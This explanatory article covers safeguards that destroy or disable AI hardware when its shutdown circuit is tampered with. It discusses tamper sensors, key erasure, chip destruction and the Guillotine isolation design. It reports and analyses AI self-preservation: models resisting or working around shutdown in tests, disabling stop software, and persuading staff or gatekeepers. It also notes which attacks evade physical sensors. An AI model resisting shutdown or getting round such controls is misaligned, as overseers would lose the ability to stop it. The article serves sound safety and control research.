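# Safeguards that destroy an AI system when its shutdown circuit is tampered with

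## What a shutdown circuit is, and why anyone would booby-trap it

A shutdown circuit is the wiring, switches and logic that let people stop a machine. On a factory press, it is a red button and the relay behind it. On an AI system, it would be whatever lets an operator cut power to the computers or halt the program running on them. A destruct-on-tamper safeguard destroys or permanently disables the machine when it detects interference with that circuit, such as someone cutting a wire, bridging a switch or opening the cabinet.

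The idea appears in fiction and in papers on how to control machines more intelligent than people. No developer has publicly reported building such a device into a frontier AI system. Claims about how it would behave therefore rest on proposals and on experience from other kinds of engineering, where the simplest example is the emergency stop.

### The emergency stop

One push latches an emergency stop button in the off position, and most models need a twist and then a pull to release it. In *What are the attributes of an emergency stop pushbutton?*, a guide for industrial engineers, Dahlen recommends a separate start button, because a machine that restarts as soon as someone resets the stop is dangerous.

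The contacts inside the stop button are "normally closed", meaning current flows through them until someone presses the button. Pressing it opens the contacts and stops the current, which causes a relay (an electrically operated switch) to cut power to the machine. If the contacts were instead normally open and closed when pressed to send a stop signal, a broken wire would disable the button. Nobody would know until they pressed it, because an open switch and a broken wire are electrically the same. With normally closed contacts, a broken wire stops the machine just as a press does. Engineers call a design fail-safe when a fault, such as a cut wire or lost power, leads to the safe state.

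The same logic applies to doors and guards. DigiKey's *Basic Understanding of Safety Circuits* describes an installation with a switch on every section of a guard, all wired in one series loop, so that the machine can't run if any section is open. Where no wire connects the operator to the machine, a signal sent at regular intervals, called a heartbeat, can replace the current, and the system treats a missing signal as a fault. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which according to the manufacturer ABB covers machinery placed on the market from 20 January 2027, requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time.

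A fail-safe loop stops the equipment if a wire breaks, but not if someone bridges the contacts with an extra wire. Current then flows even when the button is pressed, and a simple loop gives no sign that the button is dead. This is one reason the button Dahlen describes has a second set of contacts. A safety relay monitors both sets continuously and shuts the equipment down if there is a short circuit or a break. This is a modest form of tamper detection, which means sensing that someone or something has cut, opened, bypassed or altered a protected part. The relay is also hard-wired and largely independent of software, so a fault in the program that runs the machine does not disable the stop.

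### From stopping to destroying

A destruct-on-tamper safeguard can use the same circuit as the factory machine, changing only what happens when a wire is cut or bridged. In the factory, the relay opens and the machine stands still until someone repairs the fault and resets the button. With the safeguard, the same event triggers a harsher tamper response (whatever a device does once it has detected tampering), such as short-circuiting the chips or erasing their contents.

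If a destruct-on-tamper safeguard has a false trip, meaning it fires when there was no tampering, the owner loses the machine. A loose wire that trips an ordinary emergency stop only halts the factory for an hour or so. Destruction also fits poorly with the European rule that emergency stops must work "without creating additional risks" and must back up other safeguards without replacing them.

The benefit of a destructive response is harder to see, because in a fail-safe design cutting the wire already stops the machine. But whoever cut the wire can splice it, or bridge the contacts, and start the machine again. Ordinary emergency stops allow this because their designers are guarding mainly against wear, accidents and carelessness. Workers in a hurry do sometimes bypass a guard, and European rules require that guards not be easy to bypass, but the machine doesn't cause this. People who propose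 a destructive response are worried about a more determined opponent, which is sometimes the machine itself.

### Why a machine would interfere with its own switch

The standard argument for why an AI might disable its off-switch comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes his version in full. Suppose a machine's objective is to fetch coffee. If it is intelligent enough, it will work out that it will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the off-switch becomes a step towards fetching the coffee. As Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," and he holds that the same is true of curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi.

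An AI system doesn't need to be conscious or fear death to resist being shut down. In *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2024) distinguishes terminal goals, which an agent ultimately pursues, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it reach its terminal goals. Survival is instrumentally useful for almost any terminal goal. Conitzer points out that if we plan to run a system until it looks dangerous and then turn it off, it may by then be able to stop us.

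The philosopher Elliott Thornley turned the argument into a theorem, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) restates. If an agent leaves its shutdown button alone, someone presses the button with probability g. If the agent tries to prevent the press, the probability falls to f. It can also try to cause the press. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by reasoning backwards from its own later choices, and that it ranks only outcomes, with no preference about manipulating the button for its own sake. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects if the button stays unpressed to what it expects if the button is pressed will reliably try to prevent the press.

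Thornley's model contains no booby trap, but adding one shows what the device is for. Let the device fire with probability d whenever the agent interferes, whether or not the interference would have worked, and let the agent rank destruction level with shutdown. Interfering now leaves it with a chance of d + (1 − d)f of ending up off, against g for doing nothing, so interference pays only if

d < (g − f) / (1 − f).

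Suppose interference cuts the chance of a button press to 10%. If the chance was 20% before, a device that catches more than about 11% of attempts leaves the system worse off for interfering. If it was 95%, the device has to catch more than about 94%. The threat is therefore weakest against a system that expects its operators to switch it off anyway, which is when they would most want the protection. The inequality is the same for explosives as for any other response that reliably keeps the machine off, and much of the disagreement over destruction depends on this.

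Thorstad and Conitzer both question how far the self-preservation argument applies. Thorstad accepts that survival helps with many goals but denies that self-preserving behaviour follows. A system may have several goals, and some, such as respect for what people want, may count against resisting them. The argument also has to hold in the situations that matter for catastrophic risk, where the system's own acts would cause a catastrophe, but a catastrophe would wreck many of the goals it might have. Conitzer notes that Russell's phrase "more or less any" objective leaves room for exceptions. An AI whose primary goal is to be shut down would have the opposite incentive, and Conitzer's paper explores building one.

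These objections count against a confident prediction that advanced AI will resist shutdown, but much less against taking precautions, which make sense even if only some systems might resist in some circumstances. Tests in 2025 and 2026, including those that Thorstad reviews and those in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), found that current models sometimes ignore, postpone or work around a shutdown. The rates ranged from zero to most trials, depending on the model, the instructions and the setting.

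### What there is to switch off

Unlike Russell's coffee machine, present AI systems don't have a single body with a single switch. A trained model consists of its weights, which are the numbers that training produced. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs that do the heavy computation. A large model may run on thousands of these chips at several sites at once.

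Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says "there's no single plug to pull." A company can turn off individual servers, but a strong system runs across many. This is partly deliberate. The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* notes that software engineers treat a single point of failure as a serious design flaw and plan explicitly for someone cutting power to some of the machines. The techniques that keep a service running through a power cut also keep it running through an attempt to stop it, unless someone has built in a way to stop all of it.

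The shutdown circuit of a large AI system combines breakers and power controllers, spread across each building, with software that halts jobs or withdraws the permissions a program needs. AI companies are putting their effort into the software. Axios reports that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In the arrangement the company describes, an automated monitor alerts staff, who must pause the suspect activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

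A destruct-on-tamper safeguard would be in the physical part, inside a chip, a server or a cabinet. It could ruin expensive accelerators or erase the weights stored on that equipment, but it would not affect copies of the weights at another site.

### The system and the person with tools

Interference with a shutdown circuit can come from the AI system or from a human being, and the two have very different reach.

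An AI system in a data centre can act only through software, but that may be enough to prevent a shutdown. If the stop command travels over a network and a program carries it out, a system that can alter the program can disable the switch. It is helpless against physical barriers, however. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper on confining an AI that only answers questions, recommends "dumb" precautions because such an AI might conceivably hack a very advanced lock but could not kick down a wall.

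An AI that cannot reach its shutdown circuit might still find a person who can. Conitzer notes that a system confined to text messages could convince someone to change the computers it runs on. The Oracle AI paper cites a role-playing experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI and talked three out of five human gatekeepers into letting him out, although each stood to gain $10 by refusing. Five games with $10 at stake are weak evidence, but they suggest that a safeguard should not depend on a gatekeeper's resolve. Hastings-Woodhouse raises a simpler possibility, that an AI persuades its overseers not to switch it off. The safeguard would not fire in that case, because nobody would have tampered with the shutdown circuit.

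A person with tools may be a thief after the weights, an insider, or an engineer who finds the safeguard a nuisance. They can cut, drill and unscrew, and can perhaps take the equipment away and work on it without hurrying. The EU's regulation already requires machine control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties where the risks warrant it.

Protection against one of these tamperers may be useless against the other. A conductive mesh around a server would detect a drill but would not stop a system from rewriting the code behind the stop command. A hard-wired relay keeps software from interfering with the switch, but somebody with a screwdriver and a piece of wire can bypass it. A person whom an AI has persuaded to help is the hardest case, because he can use tools on the system's behalf and may well have a key to the building.

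### Armed AIs and tripwires

William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) has a similar safeguard. In a passage that Angry Bear's review of *Neuromancer* (2025) reprints, the hacker Case learns that every AI ever built "has an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead". The trigger isn't tampering, as it would be on a destruct-on-tamper device, but an AI starting to work out how to make itself smarter. Turing, the authority that polices AIs in the novel, will wipe any AI that does this. Case does the tampering in the novel. His job is to cut the "hard-wired shackles" that limit one AI's intelligence, and he turns out to be working for that AI.

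The closest suggestion in the research literature is in the Oracle AI paper. The AI would be kept in a cage "surrounded with high explosives, triggered by some willing gatekeeper", possibly inside a concrete bunker. A person would decide when to set off the explosives, so tampering would not trigger them automatically.

The automatic trigger has its own history, under the name "tripwire". In computer security, Kim and Spafford describe Tripwire, a program first released in November 1992, which monitors a computer's files for additions, deletions and changes but leaves the response to the administrator. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its meaning in AI safety in *Superintelligence* (2014). Grace, in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13*, summarises his tripwires as tests that a system undergoes without its knowledge, followed by a shutdown if it crosses some boundary in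 its behaviour, abilities or content. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) and LessWrong's *Tripwire* define the term in much the same way. The word has since gained another meaning in AI policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses it for an AI capability dangerous enough to warrant strong and possibly costly precautions. This kind of tripwire triggers a company's commitment and involves no mechanism.

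In the broadest sense, a tripwire is a condition that automatically triggers a safeguard, and a destruct-on-tamper device is a tripwire whose condition is interference with the shutdown circuit. A reader commenting under Grace's notes remarked that automated self-destruction had seldom been discussed, and pointed to the Oracle AI work as the exception. Bostrom's tripwires respond less violently and work best when the system does not know about them, whereas a booby-trapped switch can deter only a system, or a thief, that knows about it. Bostrom's tripwires also have to detect dangerous thoughts or actions, and Conitzer warns that people may not know what to look for, especially in a system that is trying to avoid detection. Checking whether a wire is intact is far easier, but it cannot detect a system that does harm without touching the wire.

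## How tampering is detected and how the hardware is destroyed

A destruct-on-tamper safeguard needs a sensor, logic to determine whether a reading means tampering, a store of energy and a tamper response. For example, an operator might use one to protect the cable from a stop button on a data-centre wall to a server in a locked cabinet. This example is imaginary, but burglar alarms, bank equipment and weapons contain versions of all four parts.

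### A supervised loop

The loop in a basic emergency stop has only two states, current and no current, so bridging the contacts leaves no trace. A supervised loop, common in alarm systems, has resistors in it, so that a bridge changes the current just as a cut does. In the imaginary device, a 12-volt supply in the cabinet drives current through a 1 kΩ resistor beside it, along the cable, through a 2 kΩ resistor inside the button's housing, and back again. Current is voltage divided by resistance, so an intact loop carries

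12 V / (1 kΩ + 2 kΩ) = 4 mA.

If someone cuts the cable, the current falls to 0 mA. If someone joins the cable's two wires, they short out the 2 kΩ resistor, and the current rises to 12 mA because only the 1 kΩ resistor still limits it. A monitor in the cabinet treats any departure from 4 mA as tampering.

The current in a real loop never stays at exactly 4 mA. A supply that drifts by 5% either way moves it between 3.8 and 4.2 mA without any tampering, so the designer has to treat a range of currents as normal, say 3.5 to 4.5 mA. A narrower range detects subtler interference but produces more false trips.

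Unlike an ordinary emergency stop, a destruct device has to distinguish a press of the stop button from a broken wire. Otherwise, pressing the button would destroy the server. One solution is a button that adds another 3 kΩ to the loop when pressed. This drops the current to 2 mA, and the monitor treats only that value as a stop command.

### Deciding, and having the energy to act

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) consider how to protect AI chips against tampering. Their aim is to let governments and companies check what others do with their chips, so both address tampering by the chips' owner, who has tools and time, rather than by an AI system trying to stay switched on.

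The decision logic has to be fast, because a tamperer who reaches it before it responds can disable it. Petrie and Aarne put the response time of continuous electrical sensing at close to a millisecond. They also suggest spreading sensors around the hardware and letting each trigger the response independently, so that there is no single part to attack. O'Gara and colleagues propose that several protective mechanisms check and trigger one another. Either arrangement makes the safeguard less likely to fail when it is needed, but adds components that can trigger it by mistake.

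If the device drew its power only from the building, unplugging the server would disarm it. It therefore needs a battery for the sensors and, for a violent response, a capacitor or another store that releases energy quickly. O'Gara and colleagues describe layered batteries. If the large outer ones were removed, the small inner ones would trigger the response after a delay long enough for ordinary maintenance. A capacitor could also trigger the response when the batteries are nearly flat.

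That last rule means that neglecting the battery destroys the machine, but without the rule, the same neglect would leave it unprotected. An ordinary emergency stop avoids this dilemma because its safe state is standing still, which causes little loss and needs no energy.

Erasing data can work in a similar way. Hardware security modules are sealed computers in which banks and governments keep cryptographic keys. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, explains that early models ran the power line of the key memory through switches under the lid. Opening the lid cut the power, and the memory lost the keys. This erasure needed no energy, whereas burning out a chip does and would fail if the battery were dead. But some memory retains its contents for several seconds after losing power, so a careful design has to wipe the keys actively.

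### Wrapping the machine in a sensor

A loop can protect a cable, but a person with a drill can reach a circuit board from any side, so designers of security modules turned the whole enclosure into a sensor. *Tamper Resistance* traces this development through IBM's products. A system from the mid-1980s had fine wire wound loosely around the electronics and set in epoxy, so that cutting into the block would probably break the wire and erase the keys. The IBM 4758, the leading commercial module of the early 2000s, had a flexible sheet containing four overlapping zigzag conductors.

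This kind of conductive mesh is a supervised loop folded over a surface. According to *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019), the lines on the most sensitive layer of the later IBM 4765 are at most 0.3 mm apart. Four layers of tracks overlap so that no gap is visible, and a circuit inside continuously measures their resistance. A module from HP had a coarser mesh, with 1 mm lines, in two covers that pressed against the circuit board. Prying the covers apart relieved the pressure and opened electrical contacts.

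Resistance changes only when something damages the tracks. Capacitance, the charge that two separated conductors hold at a given voltage, also depends on the distance between them and on what is nearby, so a capacitive mesh can detect an object close to the tracks as well as a break in them.

Radio waves can monitor the space inside an enclosure instead of its surface. A transmitter inside a closed metal case produces a pattern of reflections that depends on the case and everything in it, so opening a panel or inserting a tool changes the pattern. Petrie and Aarne note that tests of the prototype they cite used only metal probes, so it is less clear how well the method detects other materials. Designers can add sensors for light, temperature, radiation and abnormal voltage to any of these enclosures.

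### Enclosures that hold their own key

All these sensors need continuous power, even in storage and transit, so they need a battery. A physical unclonable function (PUF) can avoid this. It derives a secret key from an object's tiny manufacturing variations, which nobody can predict or reproduce. If the object is the enclosure, damaging it destroys the key.

Vincent Immler and colleagues presented such an envelope, called B-TREPID, in 2018. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes it as 18.5 by 9 cm, about 0.3 mm thick, and wrapped around a casing that holds the circuit board. It has two layers of 16 copper electrodes each, separated by insulating plastic, and copper shielding on the outside. No two copper tracks are manufactured exactly alike, so the capacitance differs slightly at each place where the electrodes overlap.

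At the factory, a circuit inside the enclosure measures the capacitances, computes a key from them, encrypts the device's sensitive data with it and then discards the key. Every time the device starts, the circuit measures again and rebuilds the key, using error-correction data to cancel out noise. If someone has drilled through the enclosure in the meantime, the measurements produce the wrong key and the data stay encrypted. While the device is running, the circuit keeps measuring and erases the key and any decrypted data if the readings change.

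The most detailed measurements come from a later design, a pair of covers for the top and bottom of a circuit board, which Immler and colleagues made with ordinary flexible-circuit technology. They tested 115 of the top covers, each of which gave 128 readings. The readings varied with a standard deviation of about 30 femtofarads (a femtofarad is 10⁻¹⁵ farads). The measurement noise was 1.7 femtofarads, so the random differences that make up the key were about 17 times larger than the noise. Under ideal conditions, the readings from one cover contained about 665 bits of randomness, more than twice what a 256-bit key needs.

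Immler and colleagues then drilled holes in some covers. A single hole 0.3 mm across spoiled at least 23 of the 128 readings. They estimate that this destroys about 80 bits of the secret, so anyone guessing the key would face about 2⁸⁰ possibilities, or a million billion billion. They don't claim protection against every attack, and some of their attempts to repair the damage after drilling reduced the loss considerably.

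A PUF protects secrets well, but it disables a machine only indirectly. Petrie and Aarne point out that losing the key stops an accelerator only if the key unlocks something the accelerator cannot run without, such as its firmware, the low-level code that operates the chip. Each enclosure has its own key, but thousands of chips may use the same firmware, so one leaked copy could be enough to get all of them working again. Petrie and Aarne also warn that deriving a key may take seconds, which is too slow for some attacks, so they recommend combining a PUF with continuous sensing.

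### From erased keys to a shattered chip

Once the logic has detected tampering, the designer can attach almost any response to it. O'Gara and colleagues list a range of options without ranking them. Arranged roughly by how much the owner could recover, they are:

| Response | What the owner loses | What recovery would take |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroization | Keys, and access to whatever they encrypt | Reloading the keys, if a copy exists |
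| Deleting calibration data | Settings without which the chip's connections do not work | Restoring the settings, probably with the manufacturer's help |
| Blowing fuses | Settings or connections built permanently into the chip | In most cases a new chip |
| High voltage | Transistors | A new chip |
| Heat, acid or shattering | The silicon itself | A new chip and perhaps a new board |

Zeroization means immediately erasing the secret keys or data that a device needs to work. It suits AI weights because the device doesn't have to erase the stored weights themselves. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight, but if storage holds the weights only in encrypted form, erasing a 32-byte key makes them all unreadable almost at once. The device must still erase the working copy in the accelerators' memory.

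An accelerator that has lost one set of weights can run another. To make the chip useless, the designer has to disable the chip itself, which O'Gara and colleagues consider harder than deleting information. They suggest putting some essential circuitry in a reprogrammable part of the chip, so that deleting that part's configuration disables the chip. Another method is to delete the key a chip needs to start up, which causes no physical damage but stops the chip from working until someone restores the key.

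A chip can contain fuses, which are tiny links that a pulse of current breaks permanently, or antifuses, which start out open and close permanently under high voltage. Petrie and Aarne describe a chip with thousands or millions of antifuses spread through it, which works only while they are in the right configuration. Triggering them at random would permanently disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne rate this method as highly effective, but manufacturers would have to design it in from the start, so it can't be added to accelerators already in data centres.

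An overvoltage device is easier to add to existing hardware. Its capacitors charge during normal operation and, on a tamper signal, discharge into sensitive parts of the chip at a voltage the transistors can't withstand. Petrie and Aarne think relatively simple additions to existing circuits would be enough, and they recommend it for retrofitting.

The remaining methods destroy the silicon. In one, an electrical pulse ignites nanothermite, a thin reactive layer on the chip's surface that burns very hot. Other researchers have released acid onto silicon or shattered a chip with a material that expands when heated. Petrie and Aarne call nanothermite the more experimental of the options they discuss. Thermal destruction has a military precedent. *Tamper Resistance* mentions a wartime American cipher machine with thermite charges, and present-day military devices that seal memory chips in steel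 cans with a charge just large enough to destroy the chip without letting gas escape. These chips are much smaller targets than an accelerator on a crowded board.

### Why a short circuit may destroy nothing

Short-circuiting a machine is often among the mildest responses to tampering. Power engineers use a deliberate short across a supply, called a crowbar circuit, to protect equipment. The name comes from the idea of dropping a crowbar across the terminals. If the voltage rises too high, an electronic switch connects the two sides of the supply. A very large current flows through the switch instead of the equipment, the voltage collapses, and a fuse blows or a breaker trips.

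Suppose a 12-volt supply and its wiring have a resistance of 9 milliohms and the crowbar has 1 milliohm. The current through the short is

12 V / 10 mΩ = 1,200 A,

which would trip any ordinary breaker. But the voltage across the crowbar, and across the chips connected in parallel with it, is only 1,200 A × 1 mΩ = 1.2 V. The chips receive a tenth of their normal voltage, so they stop working but don't burn. Many modern power supplies also limit their own current and may shut down before a fuse has time to blow.

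The owner can then remove the short, replace the fuse or reset the breaker, and start the machine again. Ruining the accelerators requires excess voltage, and a crowbar lowers the voltage across them, so any lasting damage is more likely to be in the supply and wiring. A crowbar can serve as a fast off-switch, but as a tamper response it is no more permanent than an ordinary emergency stop.

### Strong links and weak links

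Apart from the PUF, most of the devices described so far are active. They need a working sensor and, except for the early lid switches, a supply of energy. Nuclear weapons contain passive safeguards that work by breaking.

Nuclear weapon designers have to make sure that a fire, a crash or a lightning strike cannot send power to the detonators. They surround the critical electrical components with an insulating barrier and let power through only by way of strong links. A strong link is a switch built to stay open, even in a severe accident, until it receives a specific signal. Inside the barrier are weak links, components that the weapon needs to detonate and that fail irreversibly under abnormal conditions. One example is a capacitor that permanently stops holding charge when it gets too hot, with no need for a battery or sensor to detect the fire. It fails before the heat can damage the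 strong link or the barrier, and after that the weapon cannot detonate as designed, even if stray current gets in.

A weak link of this kind would be little use on a stop cable, because it responds to conditions that physically change it, such as heat. Cutting a cable at room temperature creates no such condition, and neither does software that rewrites a stop command. But the order of failure is worth copying, so that a machine loses its ability to run before people lose their ability to stop it. The early security modules failed in this order, because their lid switches cut power to the keys before anyone could reach them. A PUF enclosure does too, because the part that a tamperer must break is also the source of the key.

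### What the deployed devices do

Hardware security modules are the best commercial evidence that automatic tamper responses work. The US government's standard for them, FIPS 140, has four levels. At level 2, tampering has to leave visible evidence. At level 3, opening a cover has to erase the keys. Level 4 requires protection on every side, immediate erasure of the keys if anything penetrates the enclosure, and safeguards against abnormal temperature and voltage. Immler and colleagues found one HP module with certificates at both level 3 and level 4. The only apparent difference was that the level 4 version also erased its keys outside a certain temperature range.

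Petrie and Aarne counted only four products at the top level in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, though it was unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state. Their makers publish little about how they work, which makes them hard to assess independently.

The IBM 4758 was the first commercial product certified at the highest level of the original 1994 standard. Anderson and his students spent much of 2000 to 2005 looking for weaknesses in it. According to *Tamper Resistance*, they never worked out how to attack the hardware. They did find flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it, which allowed a series of permitted commands to make the module leak keys. These commands did not trigger the physical sensors because nobody had touched the enclosure. An AI system confined to software would likewise be limited to sending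 commands, which those sensors do not detect.

These modules also need careful handling once armed. The battery-backed ones leave the factory with their sensors already running, and Immler and colleagues report that manufacturers typically send them by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs to avoid false alarms in transit. The IBM 4765's specified operating range is only 10 to 35 °C. The standard response to tampering in these commercial products is zeroization, with no attempt to burn or shatter the processor. They are therefore good evidence that devices can detect tampering and erase keys, but little evidence about whether anyone can reliably destroy a large accelerator.

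### Why accelerators are hard to enclose

Most research on tamper protection concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards. AI accelerators give off far more heat, all of which has to cross the security boundary, and an attacker can also insert tools through the openings used for cooling. Petrie and Aarne give a figure of up to 1,200 watts for a single Nvidia B200 chip, about as much as a small electric heater. At that rate, the 72 accelerators in one of Nvidia's NVL72 racks would give off about 86 kilowatts.

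Designers could place the protective layer between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to be extremely thin and conduct heat very well. Or they could enclose the cooling plate too and let air or liquid pass through the wall. For air, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path to the inside, with radio sensing to detect changes in its shape. For liquid, they suggest a sealed coolant loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop at the boundary. These ideas still need to be developed and tested.

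Fast connections between chips are also hard to secure. Accelerators training a large model exchange data constantly, and a modern network controller handles up to 800 gigabits per second. If each chip has its own enclosure, every link between chips runs outside the enclosures, so the hardware has to encrypt the data at full speed. An enclosure around a whole rack keeps more of the links inside, and it is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around any particular chip.

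A larger enclosure is harder to maintain, however, because, for security, nobody should open it once it is sealed. If each accelerator has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, a sealed rack of 72 has a 77% chance of at least one failure that year (1 − 0.98⁷²). The operator could install spares and leave failed chips in place. Petrie and Aarne think this would be easier in a rack like the NVL72, where chips connect through a central hub, than in the grid layout Google uses, where one failed chip disrupts the routes around it. A larger enclosure also has more surface to protect, and a successful break-in exposes every chip inside.

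No enclosure can contain the whole shutdown circuit, because people have to be able to reach the stop button. The button's cable must pass through the enclosure wall, like the power, coolant and data lines, and the part of the circuit outside depends on the supervised loop to detect tampering.

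## The case for destruction as the last layer

People who propose destroying a dangerous AI system usually accept that the ordinary off-switch comes first. They want a backup in case software has disabled the stop command or somebody has talked the staff out of using it. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means layering different safeguards so that one failure does not defeat them all.

### A layer that fails separately

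Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, models AI confinement on the safety systems of a nuclear power station. If a station has four layers of protection that fail independently, each one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates understates the chance that they all fail if they share a weakness. Suppose a software stop fails in 10% of emergencies, and so does its backup. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1% of emergencies. If the backup fails half the time that the stop does, both fail in 5%. Turchin acknowledges that multiplying probabilities may mislead when the layers face an intelligent opponent, because an agent capable enough to pass one layer may be capable enough to pass them all.

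Two programs on the same network probably share many weaknesses. A hard-wired circuit with its own energy supply shares fewer of them, which is the best argument for making the last layer physical. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) similarly argues that limits on AI belong in hardware, where neither applications nor system software can bypass them. However, it proposes slowing chips down by degrees, so it supports a physical layer but not a destructive one.

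In *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) propose simple circuit breakers that a superintelligence cannot reach, because they expect it to have a lasting advantage in complex systems. They also respond to the proofs that nobody can contain or control a superintelligence, one of which is Yampolskiy's own. They think these proofs assume that the protection has to be in the AI's code and that people have to predict the AI's behaviour, but a device that measures the current in a wire doesn't need such predictions.

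The physical layer loses its independence, however, if the AI can alter a program that decides when it fires.

### What staff cannot undo

Staff can restart a machine that they have only switched off. The person who restarts it might be an employee whom the AI persuaded before the shutdown, someone who took a bribe, or a manager losing money while the machine stands idle. If the chance of a restart is 2% a month, the chance of one within five years is about 70% (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). Destroying the machine removes the temptation to restart it.

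After the hardware is destroyed, someone determined to run the model again could still buy new accelerators and load another copy of the weights, if one exists. Destruction can't prevent a restart in that case, but it makes one slower, more expensive and harder to hide. One person can restore power by quietly closing a breaker at night, while replacing a hall full of accelerators takes purchase orders, deliveries and many people's cooperation.

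### Guillotine

*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) presents the most detailed design with a destructive layer. It combines specially designed chips and physical kill switches with a hypervisor, a program that runs other software in isolation and controls its access to the hardware. The AI model runs on its own processor cores. Separate hypervisor cores, with memory that the model cannot reach, can pause the model, inspect its memory or cut power to its cores. Everything the model sends or receives must pass through the hypervisor cores.

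The design has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model can send and receive anything the sandbox normally allows | Nothing to reverse |
| Probation | Guillotine restricts the model's inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed logs | Lift the restrictions |
| Severed | The model loses all contact with the outside, but its cores keep running so that the hypervisor can examine them | Restore contact |
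| Offline | All cores lose power, and the kill switches disconnect the network and power cables | Reconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | As offline, but the kill switches also damage the cables | Replace the cables by hand |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding, an electromagnetic pulse or some other physical means destroys the cores, cables, cooling and other infrastructure | Rebuild the site |

Seven administrators control these levels from a dedicated console. Any three can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five. An AI would therefore have to win over five administrators either to prevent tighter isolation, since three loyal ones can impose it, or to get out of isolation. If each administrator has an independent 20% chance of being corruptible, the chance that at least five are is about 0.5%. The true risk is probably higher, because a system persuasive enough to win over one administrator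 is more likely to win over the next.

Mickens and colleagues do not set a higher threshold for immolation, so three administrators could also destroy the data centre. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least three are corruptible is about 15%. An AI trying to keep running would have no use for three such votes, but a competitor or a foreign government might. Five persuaded administrators can bring a model back from the offline level, but no vote could restore the equipment after immolation.

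The control console and the hypervisor cores exchange regular heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, or if the hypervisor fails one of its internal checks, Guillotine goes to the offline level, which is reversible. In other cases, a program that looks for misbehaviour alerts the console, which then arranges the change of level. The hypervisor can tighten the isolation on its own but can never relax it. The paper doesn't limit how far the hypervisor can tighten it, but describes no event that automatically leads to decapitation or immolation.

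Tampering with the hardware doesn't trigger destruction either. Guillotine's chips would resist tampering and show signs of it. Inspectors would check them periodically and look for new hardware, in case the model had persuaded a technician to install some.

Mickens and colleagues want the law to require in-person audits of the tamper-resistant enclosures and of the equipment for decapitation and immolation. They model these audits on the inspections that verify nuclear arms treaties and on the rules for handling the keys that secure the web. Such audits would matter more for immolation than for the milder levels, because operators can practise disconnecting a cable but can't test a whole immolation system on a working data centre. A defect could therefore go unnoticed until they need the system.

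Guillotine is a proposal for systems that did not exist when Mickens and colleagues wrote, and they acknowledge that their discussion is speculative.

### Why destruction is not automatic

Mickens and colleagues give no reason for stopping at the offline level when a heartbeat fails, but the economics suggest one. A heartbeat can fail because an AI is attacking the console, or because a cable has come loose. Going offline is a cheap response to both. Let p be the chance that an alarm is genuine, r the chance that a dangerous system would get running again from the offline level, H the harm it would then do, and C the cost of the equipment. Destroying the equipment as well as taking it offline is worthwhile only if

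p × r × H > C.

If p is 1%, r is 5% and the equipment costs $100 million, the harm has to exceed $200 billion. Few thefts of a model would do that much damage, but a catastrophe that killed millions of people would. The case for destruction is therefore strongest for people who take such catastrophes seriously, and with these figures they should accept it even when 99 out of 100 alarms are false.

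However, no operator would tolerate losing 99 data centres for nothing, and owners might quietly disconnect an automatic destruct device to avoid false alarms, which would then protect nobody. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) warns that developers might ignore or disable tripwires that seem to give false positives, "to disastrous effect", and treats this as a research topic in its own right.

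Destruction also erases evidence, and a fire may leave little to study. At Guillotine's severed level, by contrast, the hypervisor can be used to examine what the model was doing and feed it simulated inputs, which might reveal whether other systems have the same fault.

An automatic device would help saboteurs too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to seize a monopoly on powerful AI, and so deter one another from trying. If a data centre were built to burn down whenever a particular cable was cut, a rival state could destroy it by cutting that cable.

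Other proposals also keep the automatic response reversible. Turchin lists eight ways to turn an AI off, ranging from a safe mode inside the program to shutting down the world's internet and electricity. One is a bomb that destroys the computer, perhaps with an electromagnetic pulse or a nuclear explosion, but he doesn't connect it to tamper detection. An attempt to read or change the AI's source code would set off his circuit breakers, but his general rule is that triggers stop the AI until its owners decide to restart it. Another method cuts the power unless people confirm, say once an hour, that the AI should keep running. He gives boxing, which means isolating an AI from the outside world, about a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI, and he does not expect even his full set of defences to hold a superintelligence.

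The forum post *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* proposes a mechanical timer that cuts power to a cluster of accelerators unless a person resets it. Its author thinks companies would accept such a switch more readily than many other safety measures, partly because they can reset it if they trip it through carelessness, which they could not do with a destructive version.

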